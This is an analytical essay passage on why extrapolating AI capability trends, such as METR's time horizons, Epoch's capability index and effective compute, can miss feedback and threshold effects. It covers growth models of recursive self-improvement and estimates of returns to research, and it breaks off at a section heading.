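# Feedback and Threshold Effects Missing from Extrapolations of AI Progress

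## What a capability trend line measures and assumes

Trend extrapolation is a common way to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster fits a curve to past measurements of what AI systems can do, or of the computing power that goes into them, and extends it into the future. Several of these measurements fall close to a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, which means that the quantity grows exponentially, doubling at a fixed interval. Human researchers have done most of the research behind this growth so far. If AI systems begin to do that research themselves, the line may underestimate future progress. Whether it does depends on what the line measures and on what has kept it straight.

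### Three quantities that forecasters extrapolate

Most tests of AI ability are of little use for measuring a long trend. According to the Second Thoughts newsletter essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, AI systems learn to ace a test soon after it appears, researchers write a harder one, and scores on the two tests are not comparable.

The *time horizon* gets round this by grading tasks according to how long they take a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest include a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script, while one of the hardest is an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that simulates share trading. Skilled professionals attempted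 most of the tasks, and the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) became the length of the task. The team then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted a curve:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling every 207 days. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but doubled at about the same pace.

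Each step on this chart is a doubling of the task length at which a system has even odds of success. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, points out that this length is not the time an agent can work unattended. Equal steps also don't represent equal gains. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's later suite of 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a system gets from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

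The same two statisticians note in the chart's favour that METR doesn't use release dates to calculate horizons, so the exponential trend is a finding from the data, not a product of the method. But the suite stops at tasks of about 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer tasks must keep the same relation between human time and difficulty. A forecast of month-long horizons therefore assumes both that the trend will continue and that this relation will hold for longer tasks.

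The tasks are also tidy. Kwa and colleagues scored them on 16 "messiness" factors, such as unclear goals or a changing environment, and the average score was 3.2. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. This difference matters more for feedback effects than for most uses of the chart, because the feedback depends on speeding up research.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) covers a wider range of tasks, but its unit is less natural. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which models each benchmark score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope particular to the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores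 50%. The data included 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with enough overlap in which benchmarks the models were tested on for a single fit to rank all the models, including pairs with no benchmark in common.

The resulting scale has no fixed zero or unit, so Epoch defines it using two models. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Ho and colleagues also found that capability on their scale rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Based on their figures and the two anchor scores, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to very roughly five ECI points. A straight ECI line on an ordinary axis therefore describes the same kind of growth as a straight horizon line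 on a logarithmic axis.

*Effective compute* is a measure of input, equal to the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines that efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves the compute needed, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed about sixfold a year, though their range ran from no gain to fiftyfold. In their model, every tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same amount to capability, about 70% of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 on their central estimate.

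### A constant doubling time is a claim about causes

If capability rises by a fixed amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, then even steady progress requires effective compute to keep multiplying. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better algorithms alone would deliver about 0.3 of that, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. Larger training runs account for the rest. If training compute stopped growing while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the slope of the trend line would fall by a little under half.

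Better algorithms have inputs of their own. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which in its usual form gives

growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

where A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. When β is above zero, each advance lowers the growth rate unless more research effort makes up for it. Take the simple case in which both exponents equal 1. A laboratory whose algorithms double in efficiency every year must then double its research staff every year merely to keep that pace. With a fixed staff, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

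The inputs did grow about that fast. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew by a factor of two to three a year over 2023–2025, and AI chips by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The recent trend line is straight because this growth in compute and staff offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas enough to produce a roughly constant proportional gain. This balance need not last. The line flattens if hiring or chip production falls behind, and it steepens as AI systems that do research add to L without any hiring.

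Errors in the slope also shift the forecast date far more than errors in the level. Kwa and colleagues worked through an example that starts from OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes, and runs to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is about eight doublings, which take 4.8 years at 218 days each. If the starting horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later; if it were half as long, the date would be 2.4 years earlier. Uncertainty about what drives the slope can therefore shift the date by years, more than uncertainty about whether METR's tasks are realistic.

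### Feedback, and the kinds of growth it can produce

A *feedback loop* here is a process in which better AI speeds up the development of even better AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI, like most technologies, has had such loops for a long time. A trend fitted to past data therefore already includes the help AI gave its makers in those years. If coding assistants made researchers somewhat more productive in 2024, the slope reflects that help. Extending the trend in a straight line leaves out any *strengthening* of the loop after the data end.

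The idea that AI could speed up its own improvement is older than the data on AI progress. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave it its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), an essay usually dated to 1965 that opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the central argument, which is that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later turned this into a question about growth rates, asking how much extra intelligence a mind gains by reinvesting the intelligence it has. Economists then added the question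 to their growth models. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) models a self-improving AI with the equation dA/dt = A^(1+φ), where growth explodes if φ is above zero. If φ is below zero, each improvement makes the next harder to find, and growth slows even with no humans involved. The paper compares research to fishing and argues that AI may be a better fisherman but "would not change what is in the pond", meaning the ideas available to find.

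I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed. In the economists' version, it follows only for some values of φ. This is a better statement of the problem because researchers can try to measure φ instead of relying on deduction.

Most people now call all this *recursive self-improvement*, but the phrase has several meanings. Cunningham and colleagues, who trace its popularity to Yudkowsky, find that some authors apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which covers nearly every technology in history. Others, including Favaro and Clark in 2026, reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Still others use it to mean accelerating progress, with or without full automation. An AI company can truthfully report recursive self-improvement in the broad sense even if its rate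 of progress hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore prefer to ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

Growth can accelerate to different degrees. If a capability grows exponentially and doubles in four months, every later doubling also takes four months, and ten doublings take 40. Under *superexponential* growth, the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 26 months. Growth in this example is also *hyperbolic*, meaning that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, because even infinitely many doublings would fit within 40 months. Not all superexponential growth does this. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every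 date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, the formula must fail by that date.

The time horizon can become infinite without any explosion in AI progress. Kwa and colleagues observe that an AI able to do every task that human experts can do, at the chosen success rate, has an infinite horizon by definition, however long the tasks get. Its abilities could still be ordinary by expert standards. If such a system is ever built, the horizon chart must curve upward before then, and that curve alone would not show that AI research had sped up.

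### Three kinds of threshold

A *threshold effect* is a change in the pace or kind of progress once some quantity passes a critical value. People who speak of a threshold in AI progress may mean any of three quantities.

One threshold is a critical value for the strength of the feedback loop, which is a parameter of the growth process. Below this value, progress dies out when outside inputs stop growing, and above it, progress feeds itself. Exactly at this value, growth is exponential, which Cunningham and colleagues call the "knife-edge" case. Just above it, the growth rate rises so slowly that years of data might not show that the threshold had been crossed.

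Another is the share of research work that machines do. How high that share must be depends on how well the automated tasks can substitute for the others. Aghion and colleagues show that if they substitute reasonably well, growth can explode with only half of the tasks automated in both research and goods production, given favourable values for the model's other parameters. (Jones has since marked a faulty step in the published proof and pointed readers to a correct one.) If tasks cannot substitute for one another, the scarce human labour in the remaining tasks limits growth, and the critical share is 100%.

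A threshold can also mean a level of capability at which AI becomes useful in a new way. In METR's suite, the shortest tasks that could stand alone as a paid project take about an hour, so a system that can manage only ten-minute tasks can at most help with someone else's project. Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation of AI research likely once horizons reached tens of hours. They chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees start to produce value at around that point, having learned how the firm works. A trend line can stay smooth as it crosses any of these levels.

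AI capability, the share of research that AI does, and the strength of the feedback loop are loosely connected. A more capable system can do a larger share of research, and a larger share can strengthen the loop. But firms may be slow to hand work over even when a machine could do it as well and as cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues describe this gap by distinguishing "automatability" from automation. Even after firms hand the work over, the loop may stay weak if a shortage of chips still delays experiments.

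### When a forecast is conservative

A *conservative* forecast here is one that errs toward slower progress or later dates, which is the incautious direction for someone preparing for the dangers of fast progress. A straight-line forecast is not necessarily conservative, because it leaves out shortages as well as AI's growing part in research. Ho and colleagues warn that their own extrapolation could be too fast if growth in training compute slows, and that AI's contribution to research could make it too slow. As a cautionary precedent, Aghion and colleagues point out that machine computation has become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. They attribute this to the essential things that computers did little to improve.

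Both errors can also occur in a single forecast, one after the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model training where results are easy to check, until the parts it cannot improve limit further progress. Some of the easy gains are small. For example, low-level chip code that already runs at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast. A straight line drawn before such a spurt would underestimate progress for a time but could still roughly predict the date of a more distant milestone.

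## What published extrapolations include and leave out

### Forecasts that start from computing power

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s predicted too late a date, but the lack of a feedback loop was probably not the main reason. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated her "Biological Anchors" report, which estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it. As Epoch AI explains, the framework treats compute as the key bottleneck, so a forecaster can track one quantity, floating-point operations (FLOP), which are the individual arithmetic steps of a computer. Cotra also projected improvements in algorithms and converted them into extra compute. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), her median date for artificial general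 intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any cognitive task a skilled person can, was 2050.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but says a date around the 2050s is no longer plausible. According to the essay, as quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy, but algorithmic efficiency grew by 200% a year, much faster than she had assumed. At that rate efficiency triples every year, so after five years the same chips are about 240 times as useful for training.

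Cotra's framework had no term for AI doing research, and a later model by Tom Davidson kept her method and added one. Cotra's forecast was too slow, but that doesn't show that the missing feedback term was the cause. People still did most AI research in the years when the forecast fell behind, so a better estimate of ordinary algorithmic progress would have removed much of the error without any feedback term.

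Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned, also starts from compute but gives no date for AGI. Training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010. If that growth continues, the largest training runs of 2030 will use about 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times the compute used to train the leading models of 2025. Extending the 2020 trend in the same way would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

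Epoch then fits curves to benchmark scores. In 2025, it projected from these curves that AI would solve SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, in 2026. It projected that AI would solve RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that take people about eight hours, in 2027, and FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math problems, perhaps as early as 2027.

Epoch AI considers the possible shortages and finds none that must stop the trend before 2030. Its shorter *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that public human-written text will last until at least 2027, with synthetic data to supplement it, and that electrical power is unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028. Figures in the full study also imply a limit on how long the trend can run. Installed AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, and a single frontier training run occupies about 2.5% of it. If training runs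 keep growing fourfold to fivefold a year without getting longer, one run would need the entire stock within five to seven years.

Epoch's two documents differ in emphasis on automated research. The summary says there is no particular reason for algorithmic progress to accelerate, while the full study says rapid automation of AI research is difficult to rule out and describes it as a key way in which progress could beat the projections. Epoch AI calls its forecast a "fairly conservative baseline", but it is responding there to the worry that AI might stall near its current level. The study also says its forecasts could be too aggressive, because benchmarks may not represent real work and developers may tune their models to the tests.

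### Forecasts that start from measured ability

METR's time-horizon paper extrapolates the output instead of the inputs. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate is that the 50% horizon on software tasks will reach one working month in mid-2029. The 80% interval runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the paper's discussion and to mid-2031 in its introduction. If the faster pace of 2024–2025 continues, the date moves to 2027 or even late 2026.

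Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by perturbing their data 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The interval therefore covers noise in the choice of tasks, models and human times, but not a change in the trend itself or a difference between METR's tasks and real work. They attribute most of their uncertainty to the two omissions.

They discussed several ways the slope could change. One is "agency training", in which developers reward a model for completing long sequences of actions. This may have caused the recent speed-up, and it could continue or prove a one-time gain. Another is compute, since the training compute of the most impressive models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and they didn't know whether the industry could add many more factors of ten within five years. They expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, with extra investment in algorithms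 making up part of the loss.

Automated research would instead bring the one-month milestone forward, but the effect is limited because the team expects such automation only at horizons of tens of hours. Going from 20 hours to the 167 hours in a working month takes about three doublings, or 1.7 years at the long-run pace. Even if feedback made those doublings instantaneous, the milestone would arrive at most 1.7 years earlier. Feedback could change the dates of later milestones far more.

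*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. It fits the data with the product of two S-shaped curves, one for the basic language model and one for the reasoning abilities that developers added later. On this account, the basic models levelled off after early exponential growth, and rapid gains in reasoning kept overall capability rising for a time.

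A plateau is a real possibility, but its timing and level are hard to estimate from the data because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. The forecast of a plateau also requires that reasoning stops producing gains and that no new technique takes over from it, as reasoning took over from the basic models. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, despite criticizing METR's chart, still called the evidence of very quick progress compelling.

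Agreement between trend lines supports an extrapolation less than it may seem to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that compute growth, benchmark saturation and time horizons can corroborate one another. Comparing them does help catch measurement errors. But all three depend on the same growth in chips and research staff, so a shortage or a new feedback loop would make them all wrong at once.

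### Counting AI's help once

*When AI Builds AI*, a Georgetown University workshop report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. A forecaster who multiplies a trend fitted to recent years by the full speed-up expected from AI therefore double-counts the help from AI already reflected in the data.

To avoid this, let s be the factor by which AI's help multiplies the pace of progress, so that s = 1 means no help at all. Then

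future pace = measured pace × (future s ÷ average s in the fitted years)

Suppose that the use of AI sped up AI progress by 10% during the years METR used to estimate its 207-day doubling time, and that it will speed up progress by 50% a few years from now. The measured trend already includes the 10% speedup, so the rate of progress should be multiplied by 1.5 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.36, which shortens the doubling time to 152 days. Multiplying by 1.5 instead would give 138 days.

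The error is small in this example because AI helped only a little in the past, which is a reasonable guess for the years up to 2025. Epoch AI counts seven studies of how AI tools affected programmers. Six found gains of 20–70% in speed or output, while the seventh, which arguably used the most thorough method, found a 20% slowdown. Programming is only one part of AI research, so the tools probably affected the overall pace of progress less than they affected programming.

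Double counting gets worse when the forecaster fits only the latest years. Using 2024 models alone, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days. If, at the extreme, AI's help explains the whole difference from 207 days, then s was already about 1.45 in the fitted period, and a future s of 1.5 would shorten the doubling time only to 138 days. Mistakenly applying the full 1.5 to the 143-day trend gives 95 days. Over the eight doublings from o1's horizon to one month, this mistake shortens the forecast from 3.0 years to 2.1. Agency training may account for much of the faster pace, which would make the real error smaller. But the error will grow as forecasters fit trends to years in which AI did more of the work.

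If AI's help with AI research grew over the years used to fit a straight-line trend, the line reflects the average help over those years. Extrapolating it therefore understates the effect of the help AI was giving by the end of the period, and of any later increase.

Faster research also increases only the part of the slope that comes from better algorithms, which is a little over half by Ho and colleagues' central estimates. If AI made algorithms improve 50% faster, the total slope would rise by about 27%.

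### When a straight line errs on the slow side

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is a typical example of the claim that extrapolation is conservative. According to the guide, trends point to a digital worker able to do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s, and "it could be faster" because AI's help could compress three to five years of algorithmic progress into less than one. A straight line is conservative in this way only if inputs keep growing at least as fast as they did in the fitted years, AI's help rises above its past average, and the measure still tracks the same thing. If any of these conditions fails, the line can overestimate the pace of progress.

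If a chip shortage slowed the growth of training compute, more help from AI in improving algorithms could make up for it. To keep Ho and colleagues' trend on course, algorithms would have to improve about 83% faster if training compute stopped growing, or about 42% faster if its growth halved. If AI's help produced a smaller speedup than that, a straight-line extrapolation would be too optimistic.

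The shortfall is larger if algorithmic progress depends on compute, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, they find that one-month time horizons at 80% reliability arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. Their model is built to exclude runaway software progress, so it estimates the delay from slower compute growth but doesn't test whether feedback could offset it.

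The slope of a fitted trend already includes the average help AI gave during the fitted years. If inputs keep growing and AI's help stays at that average, feedback gives no reason to expect progress faster than the trend. Even if AI's help increases, it may only keep progress on the trend. For example, if laboratories expand their staff more slowly than they did in the fitted years, AI must first make up for the missing researchers before it can push progress above the trend.

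Finally, the trend line may continue while its meaning changes. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small scale with issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix them, and the AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. In one case, the maintainers needed less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, but no AI system fully succeeded in about 30 attempts.

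If this ratio held for longer tasks, a one-month horizon would correspond to between 9 and 33 hours of work by an in-house expert. The true figure is probably higher, because a newcomer spends much of a short task learning how the code works, and that learning would take up a smaller share of a month-long task. Still, AI could reach a one-month horizon on the forecast date and not be able to replace experienced staff until later.

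Measurement errors can also make the extrapolated trend too slow. METR estimates how long tasks take humans using only successful attempts, and on the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues suspect that their estimates for these tasks are too short, and that they may therefore be underestimating how fast AI is improving.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

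Another argument that extrapolation is conservative doesn't depend on feedback. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that forecasters who start from present abilities tend to miss the tasks AI will learn to do later. As an example, Erdil reprints a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics. Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, so he thinks forecasting from present abilities greatly underestimates the pace and breadth of change.

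Erdil mainly criticizes a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The calculation starts from studies estimating that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automating 23% of those would be cost-effective, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Cost savings of about 15% raise productivity on those tasks by about 17.6%, and multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives roughly 0.8%. Erdil finds this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better versions of today's language models, but he argues that the 20% won't stay fixed for ten years.

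Erdil proposes to estimate how hard the missing tasks are, using the human brain as proof that a solution exists. By his estimates, developers already have enough compute to match a brain's operation and a human lifetime of learning, and enough data for most tasks. They lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one using at most 10^45 FLOP, while AI developers have used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total. Erdil assumes the search is equally likely to succeed at each factor of ten in between. He expects the total compute used to rise a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of those 15 to 19 factors of ten and gives about a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this for doubts about the model, then adds that developers' ability to trade one kind of compute for another should push the figure back above 10%.

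The answer depends heavily on the upper limit of the search range, and that limit, 10^45, comes from thermodynamics rather than from anything known about learning algorithms. Cotra's report also started from the brain, and its date was too late because she underestimated algorithmic progress. To turn an estimate of a task's difficulty into a date, a forecaster needs a rate of progress, which usually comes from a past trend.

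Erdil also concedes that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do with minimal competence. These now include programming and much of machine-learning engineering, the tasks on which the research feedback loop most depends. His criticism applies best to forecasts that assume a fixed list of tasks, such as Acemoglu's. It applies less to METR's chart, where the trend line held even as models gained new abilities. GPT-3 failed every task in the two suites that contain METR's longer tasks, but by 2025 o3 was completing several tasks that take people more than four hours.

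That reply doesn't cover work that METR never tested. Extrapolations could err in either direction there, because the untested tasks may not have been left out at random. Second Thoughts points out that METR's suite omits kinds of problems that language models struggle with, and that AI may also improve more slowly at these. The essay compares this to manufacturing, where costs fall as production grows, but faster for solar panels than for wind turbines. If a job needs both kinds of skill, the one that improves more slowly determines when AI can do the whole job. An extrapolation can then underestimate how many new things AI will do in 2030 and still predict too early a date for AI to replace the people who do them.

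## The research feedback loop and when it sustains itself

The feedback loop sustains itself if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Much of the dispute about an intelligence explosion is over the numbers in this comparison.

### The growth equation

Written for AI software, Charles Jones's model of innovation is

g = g0 · R^λ · S^(−β)

Here S is the efficiency of the software, g is its growth rate, R is research effort from people or machines, and g0 sets the starting pace. The exponent λ discounts work that researchers do in parallel, since some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the effort makes software improve only ten times as fast. Nathan Lambert's essay *Lossy self-improvement* in effect argues that λ is low for AI researchers, because the more agents and computing power a company uses on a problem,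 the more loss and repetition it gets.

β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, has been well studied for Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found that keeping this doubling going takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971, as EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* recounts. The evidence for AI itself is less direct. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (Harrison, 2024) found that the average numbers of citations and co-authors on AI papers both rose between 1983 and 2023. This suggests that researchers must now learn more before they can contribute, so β is probably above zero, but these averages don't show how far above.

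While people do the research, steady growth in R leads to steady growth in S, at the rate where λ times the growth rate of R equals β times g, or

g = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

For chips, r was high. Research rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled roughly twenty times over the same decades, so each doubling of research produced nearly five doublings of transistors. This shows that r can stay well above 1 even as ideas get much harder to find.

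Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R gives

g = g0 · S^(λ−β)

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1, every doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, every doubling takes longer. This is how five doublings turn out when the first takes six months:

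| λ − β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 23 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| −0.2 | 6 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 10.4 | 40 |

The gap widens with time. Ten doublings take 35, 60 and 121 months.

Two forecasters who agree on r can still predict different dates, because r determines whether progress speeds up but doesn't by itself determine how sharply. The sharpness depends on λ − β, which equals β(r − 1). If r is 1.25, five doublings take 23 months when β is 0.8 and 26 months when β is 0.4.

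In the accelerating case of the table, the formula reaches infinity after 46 months. It becomes implausible well before that, because from the 14th doubling on, each one takes less than a month. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that growth can head for infinity at a finite date only if the *generation time*, the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. A laboratory that needs a month to train and test each new model cannot meet that condition. Ord also discusses superexponential growth that never reaches infinity at a finite date, a possibility he considers neglected. On his account, the economists' models make the most extreme kind of explosion look easier to reach than it is. Even without such an explosion, progress could still accelerate for years.

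### Why no level of capability marks the threshold

The condition r > 1 does not depend on S. When r is below 1, say 0.8, a fully automated laboratory slows down over time, however brilliant its AI researchers are at the start. Even I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would not set off an intelligence explosion in that case. A laboratory with mediocre AI researchers speeds up if r is 1.2, though from a slow start.

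Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, carries this idea over to laboratories where people still do part of the work. His "recursive reproduction number" resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R_AI = χa / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. Only a fraction χ of that gain remains after testing, review and installation in the next model. The last term, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R_AI is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1.

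A laboratory can therefore cross the threshold without building a better model, because more efficient checking and adoption of AI-written work raises χ, which may be enough. An AI that works without supervision may contribute little to the loop if most of its output fails evaluation. Extra chips or staff speed up progress in Burtsev's simplest model but leave R_AI unchanged, so fast progress doesn't prove that a laboratory has crossed the threshold. A steady trend doesn't rule it out, because just above the threshold the acceleration is too slight to notice.

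How fast the effect of an improvement grows depends partly on how long the improvement takes to appear in a finished successor. Burtsev finds that the effect of a small improvement cannot grow faster than ln(R_AI) divided by this delay, however much research a laboratory does. With a delay of six months, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double if R_AI is 1.2, but can double as often as every six months if R_AI is 2.

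Self-amplification can also end on its own. Burtsev assumes that any one research paradigm has a limit and that progress gets steadily harder as AI approaches it. In his reference scenario, the difficulty term σ doubles by the time AI is halfway to the limit. If R_AI started at 2 and the gain stayed constant, R_AI would fall to 1 at the halfway point, and small improvements would die away after that. A new paradigm could move the limit outward and start the process again. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, not as forecasts.

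### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses this method and concludes that r is probably above 1. Eth and Davidson imagine an AI that can do everything a remote research worker at a leading AI company can do, then ask whether software progress would accelerate if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

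Eth and Davidson gathered measurements of how quickly better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result. The computation needed to train image-recognition systems halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. It halved every four to six months for translation and every 25 days for playing the video game Dota, though the Dota figure covers a short period. They gave most weight to language models. Training efficiency for these doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% range of five to 14 months, but this leaves out improvements made after the main training run. The cost of running a language model of given ability halved every 3.6 months, but this includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose six months, roughly midway between the two, which is a fourfold gain each year.

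They compared this with the number of human researchers in the field, which they found had probably grown more slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues collect more recent estimates of software progress, which differ widely. Some cover only pretraining, the main training run on large amounts of text, while others cover the whole process of building a model. The table shows the r each estimate implies if research effort doubled or tripled every year.

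| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (pretraining, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5× (pretraining, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3× (pretraining, 2024 estimate) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5× (whole process, 2025 estimate) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 4× (Forethought) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10× (whole process, 2026 estimate) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Most of these values are at or above 1, which favours Eth and Davidson's conclusion, but the rows share weaknesses and aren't independent pieces of evidence.

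Estimates of r are weak partly because forecasters must choose what to count as research effort. The supply of AI chips has grown faster than the staff of frontier laboratories, so a forecaster who counts only people will tend to underestimate the growth in effort and overestimate r. Software progress is also hard to measure. Eth and Davidson point out that efficiency measures miss much of what makes new models useful, such as the training that turned a text predictor into a helpful assistant, and they suspect that these gains matter more than efficiency. If so, software has improved faster than the measurements show, and r is higher than estimated.

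A deeper problem is that measured software progress may depend on growth in compute. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the part of a capability gain that extra computation doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In their extreme example, better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to make use of them, so capability stops rising when compute does, whatever ideas researchers come up with. The measured r would then describe past progress correctly but would not help predict progress at a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

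Those who expect an explosion can read the same evidence more hopefully. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit ever larger runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for different algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite the Forethought report and a 2024 survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI for the finding that past software progress would not have accelerated with a constant amount of human labour. This finding implies only that β is above zero, which is compatible with r being above 1, and the Forethought report accepts it while putting r above 1. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have more recently estimated a model and concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, according to the blog Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*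 (2026). They take this as a reason to doubt an explosion. However, ideas also became harder to find in computer chips, where r was close to 5. A positive β makes an explosion less likely than a β of zero would, but whether it rules one out depends on its size relative to λ.

Better historical data may not settle the matter, because the number of researchers and the supply of chips grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes wide disagreement among experts about how much automated researchers would speed up progress, and calls for experiments. At present, any r from about 0.4 to above 2 is defensible.

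### The jump when AI takes over

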